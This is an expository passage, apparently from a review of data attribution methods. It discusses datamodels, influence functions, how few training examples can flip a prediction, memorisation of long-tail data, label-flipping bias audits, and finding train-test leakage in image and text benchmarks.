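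Someone with a datamodel could avoid training new models by refitting it on only the runs that already lacked the removed images. At α = 0.5, each removal halves the number of usable runs, so ten removals would leave about 300 of the original 300,000.

Another remedy, which Hu and colleagues point to, is to use second-order influence functions. These add a term for how the removed points affect one another, so they can detect clusters of copies. Sorting points by score is then no longer enough to find the best set, and the usual guarantee that a greedy search will find a nearly optimal one doesn't generally apply.

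*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) applies an interaction term to the reverse task, choosing which training images to keep. On two small image collections, networks trained on the images with the best first-order scores had higher test loss than networks trained on random images. The selected sets left out whole classes because adding up individual scores does not account for what the set already contains.

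### Exact answers in simpler models

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a target the label of the closest training example, so we can find the data support by counting. Suppose the seven training examples closest to a picture are dogs and the eighth is a cat. Removing all seven dogs changes the label to "cat". Removing any smaller set leaves at least one of those dogs closer than the cat, so the data support is exactly seven.

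The same count works for classifiers that take a majority vote among the closest examples. With two classes and three votes, the prediction changes from "dog" to "cat" when two of the three closest remaining examples are cats, so at most one dog can be closer than the second-closest cat. If twelve dogs are closer, changing the prediction requires removing eleven of them. These counts are exact because removing an example doesn't change the other distances.

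Linear regression is harder because every removal changes the fit. Huang and colleagues describe algorithms by Moitra and Rohatgi and by Freund and Hopkins that bound how many points someone must drop to reverse the sign of a coefficient. Some give an upper bound and others a lower bound. A lower bound rules out all sets below a certain size, which retraining can't do. If an algorithm proves that no set of fewer than six points is enough, and a refit confirms that dropping a particular set of nine reverses the sign, the smallest set has between six and nine points. If the two numbers match, the confirmed set is provably the smallest.

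These guarantees take more computation and don't always identify which points to drop. On the simulated data with 50 inputs, Moitra and Rohatgi's upper-bound algorithm took about an hour, while rescoring took 76 seconds. In data on saltmarsh sparrows, dropping one bird reversed the sign of a coefficient. The algorithm correctly estimated the number of birds to drop but didn't identify the right bird, whereas summing scores did identify it.

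### What carries over to deep networks

Retraining can still confirm that a prediction flips in a deep network, but only statistically, because the margin varies with the random seed. The lower bounds don't carry over. Kim and colleagues note that certification methods exist for decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear regression, but that these don't apply directly to neural networks because training is complex and the networks are nonlinear. Their method for neural networks ranks training labels by a rule of thumb, flips the top ones, retrains, and checks the prediction. A successful search therefore gives an upper bound, as it does with removal.

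The error bounds for influence functions don't fill this gap. Broderick and colleagues prove that their approximation is accurate when a small enough share of the data is removed, but the proof requires a smooth model whose solution changes predictably with the data. Even for such models, they don't expect the constants in the bound to be useful in practice, and the theorem may only hold for removals of less than one observation. Hu and colleagues' proofs about rescoring cover only linear regression, and their evidence for neural networks is one experiment on a small network.

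So for the CIFAR-10 predictions that Ilyas and colleagues studied, we have upper bounds on support but no useful lower bounds. Better methods could reduce the estimates a lot or hardly at all. Hu and colleagues also question whether the linear datamodeling score would reward such methods. This metric tests sums of attribution scores, so a method could do well by fitting the additive assumption rather than by measuring joint effects more accurately.

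### How stable the rankings are

Even when a search finds a set of the right size, which images it contains may depend partly on chance. In the example with ten images worth 0.12 each, any nine of them flip the prediction. A tiny change in the scores would change which nine the search returns, but not how many. Someone who treats those nine as the full explanation of the prediction would underestimate the tenth image's influence.

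Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, set out to prove how far such rankings can move when the training data change slightly. They study a simplified TRAK score, φ(x)ᵀQ⁻¹φᵢ, where φ again denotes a gradient and Q is roughly the average of φφᵀ over the training set. For a given size of change ε, they replace each score with an interval:

score ± ε × L

Here L limits how fast the score can change as the data shift. If the intervals of two training examples don't overlap, their order is certified.

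The result depends heavily on how one measures the size of a change. Q⁻¹ magnifies directions in which the training gradients hardly vary, and in their network the largest and smallest variances differed by a factor of about 270,000. With ordinary distance, L was too large to certify any of the pairs. They then measured changes relative to the variation in each direction, so that a shift along a nearly constant direction counts as large. This reduced L by a factor of 76 and let them certify 68.7% of the pairs.

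The increase from 0% to 68.7% comes from changing which changes to the data count as small. The nominal scores are the same in both cases, so the increase doesn't mean they became more stable. The percentage also depends on ε, whose value the paper does not give alongside it. The intervals come from a first-order approximation, so they are reliable only for small shifts.

The certificates also cover less of a deep network than the paper's title suggests. Li, Li and Chen used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. That layer has 5,130 parameters and is a linear classifier on fixed features. When the whole network is trained, removing an image can also change the features, which the certificates don't account for.

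A certificate also doesn't show whether the ranking is correct. For example, ranking training images by file name would be perfectly stable but useless. To test usefulness, Li, Li and Chen removed the top-scored training points and retrained. On handwritten digits, the test loss rose 2.1 times as fast as with random removals. On CIFAR-10, removing the top-scored points did not consistently lower test accuracy, and the researchers suggest that many of these points were outliers, ambiguous pictures or labelling errors. Both tests measured performance over a whole test set, so neither shows whether a stable ranking can be used to find a small set of training points whose removal flips one chosen prediction.

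## What a small data support says about a prediction

Suppose a search finds twelve training images, and retraining without them flips the prediction on a target image. The count doesn't explain why the prediction depended on so few images. The networks may have had low confidence on the target, so that removing almost any twelve helpful images would have flipped the prediction. The target may be an unusual picture whose few relatives in the training set the networks had memorised. Or the twelve images may be mislabelled or irrelevant, which would be a reason to distrust the prediction.

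### Brittle predictions can be correct and stable

A brittle prediction can be correct. Ilyas and colleagues' networks misclassify about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, but 20% of the images in their search had a support estimate below 40. Even if every misclassified image were in that 20%, about 13% of test images would be classified correctly and still have a support estimate below 40.

Brittleness also differs from sensitivity to changes in the input. To find the data support, we change the training data and keep the target fixed, whereas to test input sensitivity, we change the target and keep the model fixed. A prediction can be sensitive to one kind of change and not the other. For example, if a nearest-neighbour classifier has two training examples on a line, a dog at 0 and a cat at 10, it labels a target at 1 "dog". Removing the dog flips the prediction, so the data support has size one,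 but the target would have to move past 5 before its label changed. If there were instead 100 dogs at 0 and the target were at 4.9, we would have to remove all 100 dogs to flip the prediction, but moving the target by slightly more than 0.1 would be enough.

### Low confidence

If scores add up, the number of examples to remove is roughly the margin divided by the average weight of the top examples. That number can be small because the margin is low or because the weights are large. The table below uses invented numbers for a logistic regression on film reviews, with log-odds in place of the margin:

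| Predicted probability | Log-odds | Contribution of each top training review | Reviews to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.080 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 0.01 | 220 |

Two of these predictions flip when nine reviews are removed from the training data. One had a probability of 0.52, which is close to chance, so its nine reviews have no special importance. The other had a probability of 0.90, and most of that confidence came from the nine reviews removed.

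Yang and colleagues, whose removal tests on text classifiers were described earlier, checked how often confident predictions depend on only a few training points. They trained logistic regressions on either word counts or features from BERT. They kept BERT fixed, so removing a training text changed only the regression's weights. They looked for a set of training texts whose removal would flip the model's prediction, whether it was right or wrong. If the prediction was wrong, removing that set would correct it.

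The table compares their one-pass search with the iterative version, which looks for a smaller set inside the first:

| Task (training texts) | Features | Average set, one pass | Average set, iterative | Set found | Flip confirmed, one pass | Flip confirmed, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (6,920) | Word counts | 247 | 151 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| | BERT | 484 | 303 | 79% | 76% | 72% |
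| Essay grades (11,678) | Word counts | 352 | 134 | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| | BERT | 484 | 135 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Joy or sadness (9,025) | Word counts | 500 | 345 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| | BERT | 524 | 327 | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Hate speech (9,632) | Word counts | 808 | 415 | 67% | 65% | 60% |
| | BERT | 546 | 239 | 53% | 49% | 44% |
| Tweet sentiment (18,000) | Word counts | 345 | 177 | 99% | 98% | 91% |
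| | BERT | 858 | 569 | 90% | 73% | 68% |

The percentages are shares of all test texts, while the average sizes include only the texts for which the search found a set. The iterative search took 2.3 passes on average and shrank the sets by 31% to 72%. But retraining confirmed fewer flips in eight of the ten rows, because a smaller set leaves less room for error in the estimates.

The essay task was to predict whether an essay scored in the top tenth. For most test essays, the one-pass search went through the whole training set and the estimated probability never crossed the threshold. Nine in ten training essays are below that cutoff, so the model probably made confident negative predictions for most test essays.

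Low confidence explains some brittle predictions but not all of them. Yang and colleagues found that set size and confidence were correlated, as the additive calculation would suggest. But they also found many texts on which the model was moderately or highly confident even though removing a fairly small set of training examples would flip the prediction. Kim and colleagues report something similar for small neural networks, where changing labels flipped some predictions that started far from the decision boundary.

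To check whether a small margin explains a particular small support, someone can look at the margin before any training examples are removed. For a deep network, this margin should be averaged over several training runs. Yang and colleagues did not test whether confident predictions with small supports are more likely to be wrong, so there is no basis yet for using support size to correct a model's confidence.

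### Rare examples and memorised labels

A confident prediction can depend on a few training examples because no others resemble the target. Feldman's theory of such cases, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds in close-up, in foliage and in the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and the many rare ones form the "long tail" of the data.

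A training set will contain exactly one example from some of the rare subpopulations. If nothing else in the data reveals that example's label, a learning algorithm can fit it only by memorising it. Memorising it also helps with future examples from the same subpopulation, and how much it helps depends on how common they are. Feldman measures the expected benefit as

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

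Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, n is the number of training examples, and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once in the training set is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. Each time the algorithm fails to fit the only example from a subpopulation, its expected error increases by τ₁.

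Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. A subpopulation with only one training example then has an expected frequency, τ₁, of about 0.47/n, or one future example in 106,000. Fitting one such training example therefore improves accuracy very little, but about 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten balanced classes, guessing gets 90% of labels wrong, so a model that guessed on all these subpopulations instead of fitting their examples would lose about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points of accuracy.

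One example isn't enough to tell whether its subpopulation is rare but will recur, or is an outlier that will probably never appear again. An algorithm must therefore memorise both kinds of example to benefit from the first. The argument also applies to some mislabelled examples, provided the given label is still the best guess.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on image networks. They define the memorisation of a training example as its influence on itself:

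memorisation of i = (share of runs that give i its training label after training with i) − (share that do so after training without i)

A memorisation value near 1 means that networks learn an example's label only if they train on that example. A value near 0 means that they either can predict the label from the rest of the data or fail to learn it even when they train on the example. The estimates come from 4,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 2,000 trained on ImageNet. Since each network trained on a random 70% of the data, an image with one near-copy can have a memorisation value of about 0.3 even if removing it from the full dataset would change nothing.

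About 32% of ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. Removing memorised images also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones on CIFAR-100. If most memorised images were mislabelled or useless, we would expect removing them to lower accuracy less than removing random ones. However, the ImageNet gap of about 0.8 points is small given that nearly a third of the data was removed, and it measures the effect of the memorised images as a group rather than individually.

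Their evidence about individual test images is more relevant to data support. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, of which 774 had only one training image with an effect that large. On ImageNet, this was true of 1,298 out of 1,462 test images. The selection was fairly stable. In two CIFAR-100 runs of 2,000 networks each, about 82% of the pairs from each run also appeared in the other.

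They then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and trained 100 networks. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. The affected images make up 8.88% of the test set, so their drop accounts for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost. Removing these training images therefore reduced accuracy almost only on the test images paired with them, as the long-tail account predicts. But an effect of 15 points often won't flip a prediction, and the networks still classified nearly half of the affected images correctly.

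Some predictions depend on a single training image more because of how the data was collected than because the subject is rare. When a training image's influence on a test image was above 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together.

Retraining only the last layer would miss nearly all of this memorisation. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features, and fitted 4,000 linear classifiers on random subsets. Only 38 training images had a memorisation above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The fixed features carried information from every training image, including those left out of a given subset. A support estimate based on last-layer retraining could therefore make a prediction look much less brittle than it is.

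### Later tests of the long-tail account

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on film reviews, sentence pairs and questions sorted by topic. They fine-tuned the last layers of a small language model and used an influence function to estimate each text's influence on itself. On all three tasks, removing the most memorised texts lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. On film reviews, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The difference is about 13 of the 1,821 test reviews, averaged over five training runs.

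They also measured whether memorised reviews are unusual, which Feldman and Zhang had judged by eye. Human annotators had already marked the sentiment of individual phrases in the reviews. In an average negative review, about 23% of the phrases were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorised tenth of negative reviews and 15% in the least memorised tenth. Positive reviews showed the reverse pattern. The most memorised reviews often praised one aspect of a film and then criticised another, so a model that relies on the usual signs of approval would get them wrong.

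Other results limit where the account applies. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image an extra random label and trained an additional output layer to predict it. Because the label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can predict it only if the network's features identify individual images. They then penalised the network for producing such features. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but on CIFAR-100 even a weak penalty lowered it.

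Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset has too few examples of some patterns and hurts otherwise. Memorising particular images could also help on CIFAR-100 because it contains many near-duplicates. But they used a different architecture for each dataset, so the data may not be the only cause of the difference. Their measure also differs from Feldman and Zhang's, since a network's features could identify a very ordinary dog that the network would have classified correctly without training on it. The ImageNet result therefore contradicts the view that memorisation always helps, but not the finding that some test images depend on single training images.

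The theory also assumes a particular kind of data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how well such results carry over to more typical datasets, and that memorising errors may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorised examples can also help with new combinations of rare features. If so, a training example could support a prediction on a target that shares only one feature with it.

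A high memorisation score doesn't show that an example is useful. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that a mislabelled picture and a valuable rare one can both have a large influence on themselves. Only the valuable one also helps with at least one test example. A removal test checks for this on one test example. If the prediction was correct and retraining without a picture makes it wrong, the picture was helping, however odd it looks. *APEX* (2026) cites evidence that rare valid examples and noisy ones also follow different patterns during training, which may be another way to tell them apart.

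Someone who has already trained networks for a datamodel can estimate memorisation from the same runs. If the support images are highly memorised, correctly labelled and visibly similar to the target, the long-tail account is a good explanation. It then makes sense to collect more examples like them, because deleting the few that exist would make the prediction worse.

### Mislabelled or irrelevant points

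Yang and colleagues propose that people could use these sets to contest automated decisions. If removing a few training points would change a decision, and someone can argue that those points are mislabelled or irrelevant, they have a case for overturning it. Some laws already give people a right to contest such decisions, but a list of influential texts would be a new kind of evidence.

They give two examples, and the model was wrong in both. A test review praised a film for turning its "sex drugs and show tunes plot into something far richer", but the model classified it as negative. The iterative search found that removing one training review would have corrected the prediction. That review was negative and called its film an "overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". Both reviews contain the words "sex" and "drugs" but express opposite opinions.

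The other example is an essay about a brave cyclist, which human graders had placed in the top group but the model had not. The search again found a single training point, a lower-graded essay about the mood of a memoir. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student could reasonably call the memoir essay irrelevant and ask for a better grade.

The student's argument is weaker than it looks, because nothing suggests that the memoir essay had the wrong grade, and a grading model has to learn from essays on other subjects. In a regularised logistic regression with 11,678 training essays, a single essay usually has little effect, so the cyclist essay was probably already close to the threshold. If so, removing any one of several other essays might also have changed its grade. Yang and colleagues don't report the predicted probability for either example. If the cyclist essay's probability was near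 one half, the student would do better to argue that the model was almost undecided.

Several different sets of training examples may each flip the same prediction. Suppose a student disputes a prediction, and one such set contains five careless grades while another contains five sound ones. The student would present the careless grades, and the school could reply that the outcome depended just as much on the sound ones. For models that start from random parameter values, the set may also change with the seed.

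The search also selects points because they count against the person. A training set with irrelevant essays that lowered the student's grade probably also has some that raised it, and the search would never list those. A fairer test would be to state the reason for excluding an essay, apply it to the entire training set, and retrain. If the student's grade still improves, the objection no longer depends on which essays were selected. As Yang and colleagues say, people have to judge whether the points are accurate and relevant, since the method only identifies points with a large effect.

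### Changing labels to test for bias

Kim and colleagues (2026) test whether biased labels could have decided one person's outcome. Suppose a network predicts that a woman has a low income, and an auditor suspects that past discrimination affected the labels of similar women in the training data. The auditor can change a few of those labels, retrain the network, and see whether the prediction for her changes.

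The method first restricts which people and labels to consider. For example, it can select people whose prediction stays the same when their recorded sex changes, so a standard fairness check would find no problem. It can then limit the label changes to training records from the person's own protected group whose outcome matches the prediction. The auditor also limits how many labels can change. Kim and colleagues set this limit at 0.1% of the training labels for the larger datasets.

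To choose among the eligible labels, the method averages two rankings. One sorts the labels by their effect in the linear regression described earlier. The other compares which of the network's internal units are active for the person and for each training record, with more weight on layers near the output. The method flips the top-ranked label first, then continues down the list until the prediction changes or the budget runs out.

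On three small datasets, they could flip every eligible label in turn and retrain each time. One changed label was enough to change the prediction for 24 of 121 people in a dataset of students and 38 of 182 in a German credit dataset. Their method found 20 and 38 of these cases. On four larger datasets they tested 200 people each and compared their ranking with two simpler ways of choosing labels:

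| Dataset | Training records | Label budget | Predictions changed, their ranking | Random eligible labels | Nearest records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 3,702 | 4 | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| Default (credit cards) | 18,000 | 18 | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Bank (marketing) | 18,292 | 19 | 24 | 9 | 11 |
| Adult (income) | 27,132 | 28 | 44 | 15 | 15 |

The method changed between 9% and 22% of the predictions. These are lower bounds, because trying every combination of labels was not feasible. On Adult, flipping only the top-ranked label changed the prediction for seven people.

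The column for random labels matters because each person got up to ten retrainings for every label in the budget, or up to 280 on Adult. With so many attempts, some predictions near the boundary would change whichever labels the method flipped. On Adult, the ranking found about three times as many cases as random choice, so most of its successes probably depend on which labels it chose. Kim and colleagues also fixed the random seed, so each result describes one training run. To attribute the change to the labels, an auditor should repeat both versions of the training with several seeds and compare the averages. That would be quick here because the networks have only two hidden layers of at most 32 units each.

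Even a change that holds across seeds shows only that the outcome would have been different if those labels had been different, not that the original labels were biased. In one case, apparently from COMPAS, the method chose two training records, one identical to the person's own and the other different only in having two fewer prior offences. A network should respond to the labels of such close matches whether or not those labels are fair. In Adult the label is a recorded income, so a flipped label represents what someone might have earned without discrimination, not a corrected clerical error. Kim and colleagues leave it to experts in the social sciences to decide which records are eligible and how large the budget is, and the meaning of an audit depends heavily on both.

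## Finding similar training examples from the weights

The datamodel weights that guide a search for images to remove also lead to training images that resemble the target. For one target example, the procedure is:

1. Sort the training images by their weights in the target's datamodel.
2. Look at the five or ten images with the largest positive weights. They are usually look-alikes of the same class.
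3. Look at the five or ten images with the most negative weights. They are usually look-alikes of another class.
4. Repeat this with datamodels fitted at other values of α, which can bring up different images.

Training images with strongly negative weights are worth checking for wrong labels, because a mislabelled near-copy of the target would have such a weight. But a correctly labelled image can have one too. For example, a cat image can lower the margin on one dog image and still help networks recognise hundreds of other cats.

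The weights are estimates, and Ilyas and colleagues give no margin of error for them. They suggest confidence intervals as future work, partly to decide whether a training image is a significant predictor for a given target. Until then, a simple precaution is to fit the datamodel separately to two halves of the training runs and trust only the images that rank near the top in both fits.

*STRIDE* also gives examples from CIFAR-10, using scores estimated without retraining a network on each subset. For pictures of cats, the five training images with the most positive scores tended to be cats, and the most negative ones were often dogs or deer. For ships, the most negative images included planes and trucks.

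Nearly all of this evidence comes from visual inspection. Ilyas and colleagues picked their test images at random, which avoids cherry-picking, but neither paper measures how closely the listed images resemble the target. A fair test would need a control, because any ten dogs look somewhat like a given dog. Also judging by eye, Ilyas and colleagues found that influence functions and similar methods often failed to find similar-looking images.

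### Why look-alikes get large weights of both signs

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, give a formula that helps explain the signs. It covers only the last layer of a network, where the dot product of two examples' loss gradients splits into two factors:

gradient of target · gradient of training image = [(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [h · h′]

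Here y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, p is the network's list of class probabilities, and h is the list of features that enters the last layer. Symbols with a prime refer to the training image. TracIn, which follows individual training steps, adds up dot products of this kind.

The first factor compares the network's errors on the two images. It is positive if both predictions need the same correction, such as more probability for "dog" and less for "cat", and negative if they need opposite corrections. The second factor is large when the network's features for the two images are similar.

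Suppose the target is a dog and the network gives it a probability of 0.7 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0 for ship. Its error list, in that order, is (0.3, −0.3, 0).

| Training image | Probabilities for dog, cat, ship | Error list | Error factor | Feature factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar dog | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | (0.2, −0.2, 0) | 0.12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Cat in the same pose | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | (−0.4, 0.4, 0) | −0.24 | 10 | −2.4 |
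| Dissimilar dog | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ship | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | (−0.01, −0.01, 0.02) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The similar dog and the cat in the same pose have the largest products, with opposite signs. The dissimilar dog helps only a little, although it is harder for the network than the similar one. Training on the ship does not affect the choice between dog and cat.

This calculation explains the signs of datamodel weights better than their sizes, because it describes one step of training in one network, whereas a datamodel weight reflects many complete training runs. "Similar" here means similar in the network's features, so a plane and a bird could count as similar because both have blue sky behind them.

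### Different fractions bring up different images

Ilyas and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 target with several near-duplicates in the training set. The near-duplicates are among the images with the largest weights at α = 0.1 but not at α = 0.5, probably because at the higher fraction some of the copies are almost always in the training subset. For other targets, the datamodel at α = 0.5 finds close matches that the one at α = 0.1 misses.

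A nearest-neighbour classifier shows why more distant training examples can affect a prediction more often when each run uses a smaller fraction of the data. The fifth-closest example can affect the prediction only in runs that lack all four closer ones. If each example is present with probability p, this happens in 6% of runs at p = 0.5 and in 66% at p = 0.1. For the twentieth-closest example, the figures are about 0.0002% and 14%. Ilyas and colleagues plot the same pattern for a two-dimensional example. As α falls, the datamodel gives weight to a wider area around the target, but the weights differ less between points within that area.

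It therefore makes sense to try several fractions and look at each list separately, because averaging the weights could hide an image that stands out at only one fraction. Lists from low fractions call for more caution because they describe less accurate networks. Each new fraction requires a new set of training runs. However, Ilyas and colleagues published their datamodels, so anyone working with CIFAR-10 can compare fractions without training a network.

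### Leaked test images in CIFAR-10

These lists can help find train-test leakage, where the training set contains a near-copy of a test picture or another picture of the same scene. Testing on such pictures doesn't measure how well a network does on new ones.

Ilyas and colleagues paid crowd workers to compare each CIFAR-10 test image with ten training images chosen using its datamodel weights. Nine workers judged each test image. They were told to select exact copies, near-copies such as slightly shifted or flipped versions, and pictures of the same object, such as one car from two angles, but not pictures that merely showed the same type of object.

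The paper describes the ten candidates inconsistently. According to the main text, they were the images with the ten largest weights, but according to the appendix, they were the five with the largest weights and the five with the most negative weights. The appendix also reports that the vast majority of the potential leaks came from the top five. If the appendix is right, the annotators would not have seen a near-copy that ranked sixth.

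Ilyas and colleagues scored each test image by the largest share of annotators who selected any one of its ten candidate training images. About 10% of the test images, or roughly 1,000, scored above one half, which means that at least five of the nine annotators selected the same candidate.

CIFAR-10 doesn't record where its pictures came from, so nobody can check whether these judgements are correct. The count is also sensitive to mistakes, because each test image has ten chances to be flagged. If annotators wrongly selected an unrelated candidate 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority would agree on at least one wrong candidate for just under 1% of test images. At a 20% error rate, this would rise to 18%. In practice, annotators probably make mistakes on the same confusing pairs, so neither figure is a good estimate of the error. But a count of 10% of test images is only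 trustworthy if annotators rarely made careless selections.

The count also excludes leaks that none of the ten candidates revealed. Ilyas and colleagues mention earlier work by Barz and Denzler, who looked for duplicates by comparing network features and inspecting the closest pairs. Barz and Denzler defined a duplicate slightly differently, so the two counts would not be directly comparable.

Still, this much leakage could have raised the measured accuracy only slightly. Even if the networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 classified all 1,000 leaked images correctly, their overall accuracy of 93.0% would mean they classified 92.2% of the other 9,000 correctly.

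### Satellite images taken close together

Ilyas and colleagues could test leak detection on FMoW without annotators because its satellite images come with map coordinates. They chose a distance d and counted a test image as leaked if a training image lay within d miles of it. They counted the leak as detected if that training image had one of the ten largest weights in the test image's datamodel. Ten images picked at random from the 21,404 in the training set would include a given image about once in 2,140 attempts.

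The usual way of finding leaks is to take the ten nearest neighbours in the feature space of a pretrained network. Datamodels consistently detected a larger share of the leaks than this method as d varied. This is better evidence than the CIFAR-10 study provides, because the coordinates also reveal the leaks that a method misses.

Whether a leak is likely to involve the same scene, however, depends on the distance between the two images. FMoW's creators had already removed duplicates, yet about 20% of the test images lie within 0.25 miles of a training image and about 80% within 2.6 miles. Images a quarter of a mile apart may well show the same scene, but images two and a half miles apart usually don't, so a method that fails to connect a port with a stadium across town has not made a mistake. The detection rates at short distances are therefore the ones to look at.

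The comparison also used only one kind of network feature. Singla and colleagues found that self-supervised features did much better than label-trained ones in removal tests, so they might narrow the gap here too.

### Finding copies in newer work

A search for copies doesn't need attribution. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) compared CLIP features to look for leaks among 20 parts of seven image collections, including ImageNet. It treated two images as identical if the cosine similarity of their features was at least 0.98, and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. All seven collections had leaks. Identical pairs usually affected less than 3% of test images, near-identical pairs up to 7%, and the two together up to 10%.

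Ramos and colleagues set these thresholds to avoid false matches, so they miss many altered copies. In a check on 5,000 photographs with a threshold of 0.95, they found every unaltered copy but only 16% of the copies they had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise changed. They therefore regard their counts as conservative. The method needs only one pass of each image through one existing network, so it makes sense to start there. Datamodels are more useful for the leaks that feature distance misses, as in the satellite images.

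An image's influence on itself can also reveal duplicates. *Where Did Your Model Learn That?* (Harilal, Rege and colleagues, 2024) calculates this influence for networks trained without labels. The score estimates how much training on an image helps the network give similar features to that image and a noisy version of it. An image with a near-copy in the training set should score low, because the copy remains when the image is removed. Among CIFAR-10 cars, the five lowest-scored images all showed the same car under one training method. The lowest five included two duplicates under a second method and one under a third.

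This result again comes from looking at the images. Images with an easily recognised subject also tended to have low scores, so a low score alone doesn't identify a duplicate. It also doesn't show which other image is the copy, whereas a target's list of weights can.

In language models, leakage usually means that test questions appear in the training text. *STRIDE* fine-tuned small language models on web text mixed with copies of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The models solved 82% to 90% of the leaked problems but about 10% to 12% of the others. *STRIDE* then checked whether each leaked problem's training copy had one of the 100 highest or 100 lowest attribution scores.

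| Scores | Leaked problems whose copy they found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | About 1% |
| *STRIDE* | 33% |
| LoGRA, an influence function with compressed gradients | 62% |
| Either *STRIDE* or LoGRA | 74% |
| Text-similarity encoder, top ten matches only | 92% |

The figures for *STRIDE* and for the combination come from seven of the nine contaminated models, and those for the other two methods come from all nine. The text encoder found the copies most reliably, but it found them whether or not the model had memorised the problem (90% of the copies of memorised problems and 94% of the others). A match is therefore no evidence that the copy affected the model's answer.

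Looking only at the top of a list ranked by LoGRA score can miss training copies of leaked problems. In one model with 45 leaked problems, the training copies had very high scores for 15 problems, strongly negative scores for 12, and scores near zero for 18. A plausible explanation for the scores near zero is that once a model has memorised a text, its loss on that text is tiny, so the gradient is tiny too.

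The negative scores are harder to explain, because an exact copy should have the same gradient as the target. With the usual approximations of the Hessian, an influence function can't then give a negative score. The copy and the target may have had different forms in the calculation, for instance with different text around them. Someone checking for leaked test questions should inspect the examples with the highest and lowest scores and also run a plain text search.

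### Comparing whole weight vectors

The lists above compare a target with training images, but datamodels can also be used to compare two targets with each other. Ilyas and colleagues represent each target by the vector of its datamodel's 50,000 weights, which they call a datamodel embedding. Two targets are similar in this sense if the same training images strongly influence the networks' outputs on both.

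This can be true even if the two targets share no top training images. Suppose three targets, P, Q and R, each have three training images with weight 0.06, a hundred with weight 0.02, and the rest with weight zero. P and Q have different top images but the same hundred lower-weight images, while P and R have the same top images but different lower-weight ones.

| Pair | Top three images in common | Smaller weights in common | Cosine similarity |
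|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0 | 100 | 0.79 |
| P and R | 3 | 0 | 0.21 |

The squared length of each vector is 3 × 0.06² + 100 × 0.02² = 0.0508. The dot product of P and Q is 100 × 0.02² = 0.04, so their cosine similarity is 0.04/0.0508 = 0.79. The dot product of P and R is 3 × 0.06² = 0.0108, so their cosine similarity is 0.0108/0.0508 = 0.21.

The datamodels predict that removing the hundred images that P and Q share would lower the margin on both by 2.0. Removing the three that P and R share would lower their margins by only 0.18. Comparing just the top three images would pair P with R and miss the much stronger connection between P and Q.

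If two targets depend on no training images in common, their vectors have a similarity of zero. The similarity can also be negative, for example between a dog and a cat in the same pose, because a training image that helps one often hurts the other.

Each position in the vector stands for a particular training image, which is an advantage over ordinary network features. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this makes vectors comparable across architectures and training methods, as long as the training set is the same. The features of two separately trained networks don't correspond in this way, and researchers disagree on how to align them.

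Datamodels fitted to the same pool of networks have correlated errors, which can also make two vectors look more alike than they should. Fitting the two datamodels to separate halves of the runs before comparing them would remove this source of agreement.

### Grouping targets

To find groups of similar test images, Ilyas and colleagues used spectral clustering on the datamodel vectors of each CIFAR-10 class. They first turned the distance between every two vectors v and w into a similarity,

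similarity = exp(−‖v − w‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Treating the similarities as the strengths of links in a network of images, the algorithm then divides the images into groups so that the links between groups are weak.

With α = 0.2, the images in each group appeared to share distinctive visual features. Ilyas and colleagues show six random images from each group, but only for the groups whose members lie closest to the group's centre. We would expect these groups to look the most coherent, so they don't show how well the method works on a typical image.

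Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea quantitatively, aiming to find groups of test examples that a model gets wrong for the same reason. They used influence functions instead of datamodels, compressed each test example's vector of scores to 100 numbers, and grouped the results with K-means, which assigns each example to the group with the nearest centre.

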